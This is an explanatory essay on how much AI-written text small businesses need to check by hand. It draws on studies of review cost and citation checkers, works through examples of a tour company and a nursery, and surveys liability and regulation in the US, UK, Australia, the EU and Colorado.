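Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, describes the "verification burden" as the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate (Kansas Press Association, *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden*, 2026). A writer generally knows when a draft is finished, but a reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking. After correcting an error, the reviewer has to check again. People gradually become less vigilant because checks that find nothing can feel like wasted work.

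Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the same applies to text, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as AI systems improve, because errors will become so rare that reviewers stop expecting them.

Reviewing can also use up the time that AI saves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff had to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them, and the time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations that found drafts could add editing work.

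A nominal reviewer spends some of this time but catches few errors. If the nursery's assistant caught only a third of the errors, his $20 check would be worth $5 to the owner instead of $12. His presence could also make other people less careful. Fahn and Li, economists who write about AI and incentives, cite evidence that people scrutinize work less after an algorithm has checked it. The same could happen between two partners if the one who prompts the chatbot assumes the other will catch any mistakes.

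Tate and Yang argue that a business has to budget for proper review. A small firm can make that budget go further by defining when a check is finished. *AI Debt*, an article on the hidden costs of AI use, borrows "definition-of-done rules" from software development. For a travel blog, the rule might be that someone has opened a source for every place, price and opening time in the post, which gives the reviewer a finite list to work through.

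*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its answer. So an owner who knows a footpath well could write down its length and difficulty before opening the draft. This takes a minute or two, but it only works for subjects the owner already knows.

### How much of the output does a person need to check?

A small firm could save most of its checking time if the AI system reliably indicated which of its answers were doubtful. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested whether systems do this on six kinds of financial services paperwork: copying details from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under a regulation, summarizing a filing and comparing several filings. Ahuja ran each task three times on models from four families, in three set-ups.

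In the plain set-up, the AI did only the task. In the "governed" set-up, it also had to cite a source passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document didn't support an answer. The "verified" set-up added a second pass, in which the AI checked its output against the source and corrected it. The runs produced 5,093 scored items in total.

Ahuja then calculated how much review would be needed. A reviewer starts with the items the AI is least confident about and stops at a cut-off high enough that the errors left behind make up no more than 1% of all items. Ahuja set the cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would use a trial period to plan its later checks.

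| Set-up | Items correct | Items a person must check | Tests within the 1% limit | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Governed | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Verified | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

With plain output, the reviewer has nothing to sort by and has to check everything. Asking for citations and confidence didn't make the AI more accurate, but it let the reviewer skip about half the items. The second pass reduced checking a little further. Ahuja calls the verified set-up the only one that failed to hold the error limit, but the governed set-up also exceeded it in three of its 20 tests. A difference of one test is too small to show that the second pass did harm. The extra ten seconds would matter in a live chat but not when preparing next week's posts.

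These percentages assume that a reviewer catches every error in the items they check. A reviewer who read all the plain output and caught 80% of its errors would leave 0.8% of items wrong, which is within the limit. If the reviewer caught a third of the errors, as the doctors did when checking their drafted replies, 2.5% of items would still be wrong.

Ahuja's evidence is also limited. One independent researcher designed the tests and chose the standards, and the sample is small. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which a script generated so that the right answers would be known exactly. These documents are cleaner than real ones, so the AI probably did better on them than it would in an office. One answer in the key was still wrong, and Ahuja noticed only because a result looked implausible.

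The stated confidence was least useful for summarizing real filings, a task that resembles blogging. Ahuja scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.63 for the governed set-up, but only 0.52 for the summaries. A firm that publishes AI-written articles therefore shouldn't expect to halve its checking by asking for confidence scores.

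Citations can also mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

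The doctors judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have said it did because they already doubted their own view. The numbers are also small. But a small operator who asks a chatbot for sources should still open them, because a wrong claim with a citation may be more convincing than one without.

### What cheap checks catch and miss

The simplest check is to look up every book, place or court case that a draft names. It catches pure inventions, such as a hot spring that doesn't exist. Fake citations got past expert reviewers at the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a set of 100 fake citations that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 accepted NeurIPS papers.

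A quick lookup can miss a fabricated reference that includes details from a real publication. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined 9,012 references in survey papers about language models and found 13 fabrications. Nine of them combined parts of real publications with invented details, such as a real subject with the wrong authors. Two carried the real paper's correct identification number, so anyone who only clicked the link would have thought the reference was sound. The reviewer also has to compare the title and author. As with court cases, a lookup won't catch a false statement about a real publication.

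Software can do some of these lookups. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five citation checkers on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, so a person would still have to check 68 of the 104. HalluCiteChecker raised 20 false alarms but missed 15 faulty references. All the references came from three documents, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 faulty ones, so the checkers could rank differently on other material.

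False alarms can mislead researchers too. İlter's first audit reported that 17% of citations could not be traced, mostly because software had garbled text from PDF files. The corrected figure for fabrications was 0.14%. These citation checkers search scholarly databases, so they would help a consultant who writes reports with footnotes but not a café or tour company.

A second AI model can check ordinary prose. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested models on 1,161 real reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the sound material. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task caught all 20, but a person would have had to read 272 flagged reviews to find them. Claude is more attractive for a small firm because it requires so little human time, though it would have missed three of the 20 errors.

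Second models can also show a person where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained planted errors in half the cases. Some also saw a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, averaged across three models from different families, along with ChatGPT's general accuracy record. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the rating and the accuracy record together, so it didn't measure how much the rating helped by itself. A green light could also encourage people to check less, as Fahn and Li warn.

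Sampling is cheap, but as with the nursery's plant-care pages, it mostly measures errors rather than stopping them.

Restricting AI to tasks where mistakes do little harm prevents serious errors without anyone needing to catch them. Ahuja's results suggest restricting it by type of task as well. Every model copied details from a supplied document perfectly in every set-up, but average accuracy fell to about 80% when the models had to reconcile balances. A tour company could therefore paste in the official opening hours for the AI to copy, and do any calculations without the AI. This takes a few minutes per post, and someone still has to check that the pasted hours are current.

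A rule against publishing while the reviewer is away would have stopped the Tasmania Tours list from appearing during the owner's trip. The rule is effective only if the publishing software enforces it. Writing about AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the release, from an effective gate, which blocks it. On a website, it may be enough to give only the reviewer's account permission to publish. The rule delays publication, and it can't improve a careless review once the reviewer is back.

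### Forty posts and five hours

Suppose two partners run guided walks on a tidal coast. They publish 40 AI-written posts a month and have five hours a month to check them. Each post contains ten checkable facts, and each fact takes two minutes to look up, so they can check 150 of the 400 facts.

We assume that 4% of the facts are wrong, close to the rate for Ahuja's plain set-up, and that the partners catch 80% of the errors in the facts they check. Both numbers are guesses. Ahuja's models had the source documents, and a chatbot without them could make more errors. Beck and colleagues found a catch rate of about 80% for simple errors, and the partners would probably miss more of the subtle ones.

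The partners sort the posts by the harm an error could do. They check every fact in the six posts on tides, river crossings and difficult routes, where a mistake could injure someone. They check four facts, starting with whether the places exist, in each of the 15 posts on campsites, cafés and museums, where a mistake could waste a reader's day or money. The other 19 posts are about subjects such as favourite boots and picnic food, and the partners fully check three of them at random.

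| Possible harm | Posts | Checking time | Expected errors before checking | Errors left after sorting | Errors left if time is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6 | 2 hours | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Lost time or money | 15 | 2 hours | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Very little | 19 | 1 hour | 7.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Total | 40 | 5 hours | 16.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Sorting doesn't reduce the total number of errors, because the partners check 150 facts either way, but it leaves more of them in posts where they matter less. The dangerous posts would contain about six errors a year instead of 20.

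That result depends on careful checking. If the partners caught only a third of the errors in the facts they checked, 1.6 errors a month would remain in the dangerous posts, almost as many as if they had checked carefully but spread their time evenly.

At $30 an hour, the five hours of checking cost $150 and catch about 4.8 errors. The checking pays for itself if those errors would have cost the firm more than about $31 each on average.

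One month's sample of three low-harm posts is too small to reveal much. The partners have about a 38% chance of finding no errors in it, even though 4% of the facts are wrong. Over three months that chance falls to about 5%, so they should keep a running count of errors rather than relax after one clean sample.

The partners could also give themselves less to check. If the six dangerous posts linked to the harbour's tide table instead of stating the times, and this removed three facts from each post, they would save 36 minutes, enough to look up 18 more facts about campsites and cafés. Writing those posts themselves would avoid AI errors there, but it would take nine hours at 90 minutes a post, and they might make mistakes of their own.

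Publishing only 15 posts a month would help most, because five hours is enough to check every fact in them. With the same error and catch rates, about 1.2 errors would remain each month instead of 11.2. The firm would lose any business the other 25 posts bring in, which may be very little if most of them are about topics like boots and picnics.

If the partner who checks takes two weeks off, about 20 posts will be waiting when she returns. At the usual rate, checking them would take two and a half hours. If she has only one hour, she can check the three dangerous posts in full and postpone or delete the rest.

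## Which laws already hold a small deployer responsible?

No general law specifies how much of a small business's AI-written text a person must read, so the two walking-tour partners can divide their five hours of checking however they like. Most of the relevant law applies only after something has gone wrong. Some laws are more lenient toward a business that checked its text, and a few require review in particular situations.

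| Law | Effect on human review |
|---|---|
| Contract | Penalises the result, since the business may have to honour what its bot promised |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Rewards review, because a careful business has a defence |
| Defamation | Usually rewards review |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Requires evidence for factual claims in adverts, which in practice means reading them |
| UK consumer law | Penalises the result, but review helps against a criminal charge |
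| Australian consumer law | Mostly penalises the result |
| EU AI Act, public-interest text | Rewards review by waiving a label |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Requires human oversight from December 2027 |
| Colorado's AI law | Requires review on request after certain decisions, from January 2027 |

A penalty for the result can still give an owner a reason to check. In the nursery example, each published error cost the business $300 and its customers $700, and a $20 check was worth only $12 to the owner. If every customer recovered the $700 from her, the check would be worth $40 and she would pay for it. If only one in ten did, it would be worth $14.80 and she would still skip it. Leaving legal costs aside, the check would pay for itself only if at least two in seven customers recovered their losses.

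### Promises, careless statements and defamation

A chatbot can commit the business that runs it to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two parties' software can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the terms, and software can also make a contract with a person. So a business can't escape a sale just because no employee saw it happen.

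She has a better argument if the customer knew the offer was a mistake. In a 2005 case, Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to enforce orders for 1,606 laser printers that a web shop had listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the buyers knew the price had to be wrong. By that reasoning, a customer who talks a bot into an 80% discount would probably lose, but a customer to whom the bot offers 10% off could reasonably believe the offer was intended.

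A false statement that leads someone to buy can also be a misrepresentation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the customer had to show that the airline had been careless. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 is harder on businesses, since a customer who bought because of a false statement can claim damages unless the seller proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. If the nursery sold a lily as safe for cats, a chatbot's draft probably wouldn't supply those grounds, but a note that the assistant had compared the name with a vet's list could.

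The 1967 Act protects only people who made a contract with the business. Someone who reads the nursery's free plant guide and buys a lily elsewhere has a weaker claim. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. A US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But the publisher hadn't written the book. AI text has no separate human author, so a court might treat the business that publishes it as the author and expect more care.

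An AI-written page can also defame someone. In the United States, a private person who sues must generally show that the publisher was at least careless, so evidence of checking helps the publisher. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Failing to investigate isn't enough by itself, which could favour a publisher who never read the page and so never doubted it. A court could still find it reckless to publish accusations from a chatbot known to invent them.

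Under English law, a defamation claimant doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless, but the statement must have caused or be likely to cause serious harm. The publisher has a defence if the statement was on a matter of public interest and the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Checking the facts first makes that belief easier to defend.

### Misleading claims to customers

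#### The Federal Trade Commission and DoNotPay

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and a business can break it without meaning to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Of the general laws discussed here, this expectation comes closest to requiring pre-release review, because an owner who hasn't read an AI-written advert can't know which of its claims need evidence.

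The FTC has also applied the rule to claims about AI services. Sayyed (2026), commenting on a proposed FTC policy, confirms that Section 5 has no exemption for AI products and cites cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". A general membership cost $36 every two months at the time covered by the case, and a small-business plan cost $49.99 a month. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the service used OpenAI's ChatGPT with other software, and that DoNotPay never tested whether it worked like a human lawyer. The company hadn't employed or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal features, and its own staff hadn't tested most of them.

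Some of the allegations are about features that barely worked. A customer who wanted to sue for assault gave the chatbot a short phrase describing the incident and received a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay also offered to find hundreds of possible legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address, which the FTC said it could not do. Its site displayed praise that appeared to be from the Los Angeles Times but came from a high-school student's opinion piece.

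DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000, about what 900 general members would have paid in a year. The company also had to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 (FTC, 2025).

The order prohibits DoNotPay from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. It doesn't require a lawyer to read each letter, and doing so could have cost more than the service earned. At $300 an hour, ten minutes of a lawyer's time on one letter would cost $50, more than a member paid for two months. At the same rate, testing 100 letters for half an hour each would have cost $15,000, less than a tenth of the settlement.

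DoNotPay can also comply without testing anything, as long as it makes no claims that require testing. The order therefore protects customers from false expectations, but they may still receive a bad letter. A small translation agency that uses AI could similarly delete "checked by experts" from its website instead of hiring an expert.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed the policy Sayyed was commenting on, which is aimed at AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that, under the proposal, a wrong answer due to a model's technical limits would not by itself break Section 5. That doesn't excuse a shop that copies a hallucination into an advert, because the shop is then making the claim to its customers.

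#### The United Kingdom

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has governed misleading marketing in the UK since April 2025. A business breaks the rules if it gives false or misleading information that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a different decision about a purchase. This applies to the nursery if its website wrongly describes a rose as flowering all winter, even if the owner believed the description or a chatbot wrote it.

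Misleading customers in this way can also be a crime, but the accused has a defence if she proves that the offence resulted from a cause such as a mistake or someone else's error, and that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A record of fact checks would help her prove this, but not a record of someone pressing an approval button without reading the text.

The Act does require checking in one area. A business that publishes customer reviews, even a small shop, must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out fake ones, which AI has made much easier to write. The business doesn't need to have a person read every review.

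The Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a business has broken these rules and fine it without going to court. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A shop with a turnover of £400,000 could in theory be fined £300,000, which is 75% of its turnover, though a regulator would normally have to consider whether this was proportionate.

#### Australia

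Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. A business can break this rule without being dishonest or even careless. A tour company that advertises a hot spring that doesn't exist could break it even if the owner was abroad and had hired a good marketing firm. People who lose money as a result can sue for damages, and a separate section provides civil penalties for false claims about goods and services.

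Checking does matter for claims about the future, such as an advert for next month's parade. The Australian Consumer Law treats these claims as misleading unless the business had reasonable grounds for them and produces evidence of those grounds. An email from the parade's organiser would help, but a chatbot's article about last year's event would be poor evidence.

News publishers are exempt from section 18 for much of their ordinary content, but not for adverts. An Australian newspaper that recommended nonexistent books would therefore be much safer under this law than a bookshop that advertised them.

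### Why "the AI did it" is a weak defence

An AI system has no legal personality and no assets, so a customer who has suffered a loss has to claim against a person or company. Under a strict rule such as section 18, it makes little difference whether a person or an AI produced the false statement. Where liability depends on carelessness, blaming the AI can weaken the business's defence, because chatbot companies warn users that their systems make mistakes, and an owner who published the output unread ignored that warning.

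The same warnings can protect the developer. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings and on the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the answer. The journalist checked it and never published it. If he had printed it as news, his readers wouldn't have seen the warnings.

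Some state laws bar defendants from blaming an AI system. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. In Utah, a business accused of breaking consumer protection law can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement at issue.

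The partners on the tidal coast would have a better defence if they could show how they tried to catch errors. If a post gave the wrong closing time for a café, a dated checklist showing that they had phoned the café the previous week could persuade a court that they took reasonable care. The checklist wouldn't help much under a strict rule, but few rules would penalise them for keeping it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

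The EU AI Act requires human oversight for AI uses that it classes as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, education and credit assessment. A business that uses one of these systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Tools that write adverts, articles or answers about deliveries are mostly outside this category. If the nursery's owner uses AI to rank job applicants, she will have oversight duties for that system but not for her newsletter.

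The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and gave businesses more time to comply with the high-risk rules. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives one new deadline for stand-alone systems and another for systems that are safety components of regulated products. The amendments did not delay the labelling rules for deployers.

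| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deep fakes and some unreviewed text | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI output | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Oversee stand-alone high-risk systems | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversee high-risk systems in regulated products | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

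Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains the two dates for machine-readable marks. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the extra time doesn't cover the other labelling duties. A provider is a business that develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A shop that subscribes to a standard chatbot will usually be a deployer. But a shop that has its own bot built could be a provider, and would then have to make sure customers know the bot is AI.

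The amendments also softened a duty that applies to small businesses. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI and understand its risks. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must take measures to help staff develop those skills. Lawmakers said the stricter duty had added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller businesses. A short staff session on hallucinations might help satisfy the new rule but wouldn't guarantee that anyone checks a draft.

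#### The exemption for reviewed text

Article 50(4) deals most directly with human review. A deployer that publishes text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. The text is exempt if it "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for its publication. A freelancer's careful fact check isn't enough if nobody holds that responsibility, and naming a responsible editor isn't enough if nobody has reviewed the text.

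An AI-written article about a local election would normally need a label or a review, while a page about watering ferns probably wouldn't need either. Advice about plants that poison pets is harder to classify.

A publisher can comply by labeling the text and publishing it unread. The label costs almost nothing, while checking one of the nursery's pages costs $20. Suppose a page covered by the rule brings in $100 of profit and a label would drive away 5% of that business. Reviewing the page to avoid the label would preserve only $5 of profit. The exemption alone would justify the check only if the label drove away more than 20% of the business.

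The exemption could still matter to a newspaper whose readers distrust AI. It also gives publishers a reason to claim a review that didn't happen, as the Belgian publisher of Elle and Marie Claire did in 2025. Readers usually can't tell whether an editor reviewed an article, so the rule depends on regulators asking for evidence.

The duty to label a deep fake applies even after human review. A deep fake can be a realistic AI image of an existing place as well as of a person. If the walking-tour partners publish a photorealistic AI picture of a real beach, they may need to label it even if one of them has compared it with the beach. The Act has a lighter disclosure rule for evidently artistic or fictional works.

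The fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever is lower, so a shop with a turnover of €400,000 faces a maximum of €12,000. UK consumer law has no such reduction, so a small shop's largest possible fine there is many times higher.

### What Colorado and other states require

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

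The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers systems that materially influence important decisions about access to jobs, education, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It excludes advertising and marketing, as well as most ordinary chatbots, provided that nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. The law would not have required anyone to check the Sun-Times book list or Cursor's support emails.

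When a covered system contributes to a decision against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider, which the deployer must allow "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output.

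Suppose the nursery uses AI to rank 40 job applicants in Colorado. Reading each application properly takes half an hour, so reading all 40 takes 20 hours and costs $600 at the assistant's wage. If 39 people are rejected and four ask for a review, the reviews take two hours and cost $60. The owner also has to send 39 explanations, but she can reuse most of the wording. Review on request is therefore affordable, but a rejected applicant who doesn't know that the AI misread a date may never ask for it.

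Colorado's original AI law spared many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest paperwork. The signed text of the new law contains no exemption for employers with 40 or fewer employees, although LawFuel reports one and advises readers to verify the number. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that the new law dropped the required risk policy and impact assessment for everyone. Small firms have therefore lost their exemption, but much of the work it covered is no longer required.

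Each violation can cost up to $20,000, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must generally give a business 60 days to fix a problem if he thinks it can be fixed, but not if the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the work would need less than half a full-time employee.

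Enforcement may not start on 1 January. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the original law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or a replacement until the court rules on xAI's request to block it, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) adds that the pause lasts until 14 days after the ruling. The two accounts differ on whether xAI must file its request within 28 days of the attorney general's final rules or only after 28 days have passed. The attorney general proposed rules in August and accepted comments until at least 26 October.

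The law also faces a threat from the FTC, which suggests in a proposed policy that federal law may override even the narrower version. State Attorneys General (2026) urged the commission to abandon the policy, saying the commission was wrong to assume that AI output is inherently neutral and reliable. A policy statement can't repeal a state law, so a court would probably have to settle the dispute.

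#### Chatbots and AI-made adverts

Colorado also passed a Chatbot Safety Act in 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes duties to tell users they are talking to AI, estimate their age, protect minors and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. Operators also must not present a bot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, a restriction similar to the one on DoNotPay. A small business that runs a covered chatbot would need to build in these protections, but the listed duties don't include having a person approve each answer.

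Connecticut's 2026 law regulates chatbots and requires marks that show the origin of AI-generated media, according to Arnold & Porter. In employment cases, a business can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated system. A court can consider that the business tested the system for bias beforehand, so the law rewards checking the system rather than each decision.

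New York has a narrower rule for adverts, in force since June 2026. Anyone who produces an advert must clearly disclose that it contains an AI-generated person if they know it does. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The rule covers a café that makes its own adverts as well as a national chain, but the café can comply by adding a few words under the picture.

Other states have moved towards lighter rules. Arnold & Porter report that Utah narrowed its disclosure duties in 2025 and added protection for companies that follow recognised compliance frameworks. Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill the same year, calling it burdensome.

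### Should small firms be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is that paperwork often costs a small firm as much as a large one. If a risk assessment takes 40 hours at $30 an hour, it costs $1,200. A chain of 100 garden centres that uses one AI system pays $12 per shop, but the nursery pays the full $1,200. The nursery might protect its customers better by spending that money on checking 60 plant pages.

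Small firms also have less legal help. An owner who can't tell whether a rule covers her may pay for unnecessary advice or stop using a harmless tool. This uncertainty supports clear exclusions for low-risk uses, such as Colorado's exclusion for marketing, at least as much as it supports an exemption based on size.

The argument against is that a customer's loss doesn't depend on how many people the business employs. A cat that eats a lily needs the same treatment whether its owner read a page from a single nursery or a national chain. Headcount is also a poor guide to how many people an error can reach. The site that announced a nonexistent parade in Dublin had a small team but more than 1,400 articles, and AI makes it cheap for an even smaller firm to publish that many.

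A size limit can also move risky work to exempt firms. Suppose a law required companies with 50 or more employees to check their AI-written product pages. If the duty applied only to whoever wrote the pages, a large retailer could buy them from a three-person agency, and nobody would have to check them. The law could prevent this by making the retailer responsible for what it publishes, but then the agency's exemption would save the two firms less money.

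Exempting small firms from paperwork is easier to defend than exempting them from liability. Without a duty to write a risk assessment, the nursery's owner would still have some reason to check pages whose errors could lead to claims, but she would lose much of that reason if customers could no longer claim for their losses. Liability also lets her skip checks that cost more than the harm they prevent, while a fixed duty would make her review every page.

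## Which levers work on a deployer with little money?

The threat of a lawsuit makes a business check its AI output only if the business has enough to lose. Suppose a small company rents out kayaks and publishes AI-written guides to the local rivers. Each year there is a 1% chance that a mistake in a guide causes $200,000 of harm, for example by sending a family over a weir. Paying someone who knows the rivers to review the guides would prevent this and cost $1,000 a year. The expected harm is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000 a year, so the review is worth twice what it costs.

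But the company has only $10,000 in boats and cash, and no insurance. If a court awards the family $200,000, the company hands over its $10,000 and closes. Its expected loss is 1% of $10,000, or $100, so it skips the review and comes out $900 a year ahead.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, modelled this kind of judgment-proof business in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In the model, the owner ignores any liability beyond what the business can pay. A business with fewer assets takes less care, and below some level it takes none. The kayak company would need $100,000 at stake before the review paid for itself.

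A judgment-proof business may also continue an activity it should drop. If the guides bring in $500 a year, they aren't worth publishing, because a review costs $1,000 and unreviewed guides do $2,000 of expected harm. The company still publishes them without review, because it gains $500 and risks $100.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe when the law penalises only carelessness. Suppose a $1,000 review lowers the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4%. Under strict liability, a company that reviews its guides still pays if there is an accident, so the review saves it 0.6% of its assets. The company would need about $167,000 in assets to justify the review. If the law excuses careful companies, the review saves the full 1%, and $100,000 is enough. Under either rule, a company with $10,000 would save less than the review costs.

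An owner's personal stake also depends on the legal form of the business. A sole trader can lose savings and perhaps a house, while the owner of a limited company normally loses only what is in the company. The model also leaves out conscience and reputation. Owners who meet their customers every day may care a lot about both, which could be one reason the smallest firms in the British government's survey reported checking as often as the largest.

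### When nobody claims

Suppose only one in five such accidents leads to a successful claim, because most families blame the river or their own paddling. The kayak company's expected loss then falls from $100 to $20. A richer company with $200,000 at stake would expect to lose $400, so it would also skip the $1,000 review. Having more money at stake doesn't solve the problem if victims rarely connect the harm with the page that caused it.

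Small losses have a similar effect. If the $200,000 of harm consists of 4,000 wasted trips at $50 each, hardly anyone will sue. In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a 2024 workshop paper, Amir, Chriki and Omer give the example of Joe, whose airline cancels his $50 flight and won't refund him. A lawyer would cost $500, so he drops the claim or settles for very little. A $10 AI legal adviser would make the claim worth pursuing, even if its advice were sometimes wrong. Cheap AI could therefore increase the pressure on careless deployers as well as create more of them. But Joe's airline can pay, whereas a company with $10,000 would have nothing left after the first 200 customers won $50 each.

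Other levers have to influence such a company through something besides its finances. The grades in this table are judgements, and most are based on little evidence.

| Lever | Does it reach a firm with $10,000? | Cost to careful firms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary insurance | Rarely, because the firm has little reason to buy it | Premiums | Good theory, but doubtful for small risks |
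| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if someone will sell the cover | Premiums and proof of review | Theory that depends on what insurers can observe |
| Licensing | Yes, through future earnings | Fees and training | Sanctions on lawyers, with no clear effect so far |
| Clients and other intermediaries | Yes, if the firm depends on them | Record-keeping and later payment | A few incidents |
| AI vendors | Yes, through the tools the firm uses | Usually small | Mostly reasoning |
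| Free support | Yes, if the firm wants to check | Almost none | Indirect |

### What can an insurer see?

If the insurer charged only enough to cover expected claims, $200,000 of cover for the unreviewed guides would cost $2,000 a year. The kayak company has no financial reason to buy it, because 95% of the premium would pay for losses the company couldn't cover itself.

In Shavell's model, the effect of compulsory liability insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If the insurer can tell whether anyone reviewed the guides, it charges $2,000 for unreviewed guides and almost nothing for reviewed ones, so the company spends $1,000 on the review to save $2,000. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way and the company skips the review. The company also loses its original $100 incentive to be careful, because the insurer now pays for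 the accident.

Insurers can verify safety equipment more easily than behaviour. An insurer could confirm that the company's website won't publish a guide until a second account approves it, but it would struggle to find out whether the second person had read the guide. A discount for approval records would therefore reward approvals even when the reviewer hadn't read the guide.

An insurer can read a sample of a company's published text to judge roughly how careful the company is. Suppose it checks 20 pages. If 5% of the company's pages contain a serious error, the insurer has a 36% chance of finding none, compared with 82% if only 1% do. At $20 a page, the check would cost $400, which is a fifth of a $2,000 premium but most of a $500 one.

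Amir and colleagues propose an insurance scheme for AI legal services. Insurers would monitor how well each service performs, set premiums accordingly and pay users through a simple process instead of a lawsuit. The scheme suits a service with thousands of similar cases better than it suits a kayak company with 30 guides.

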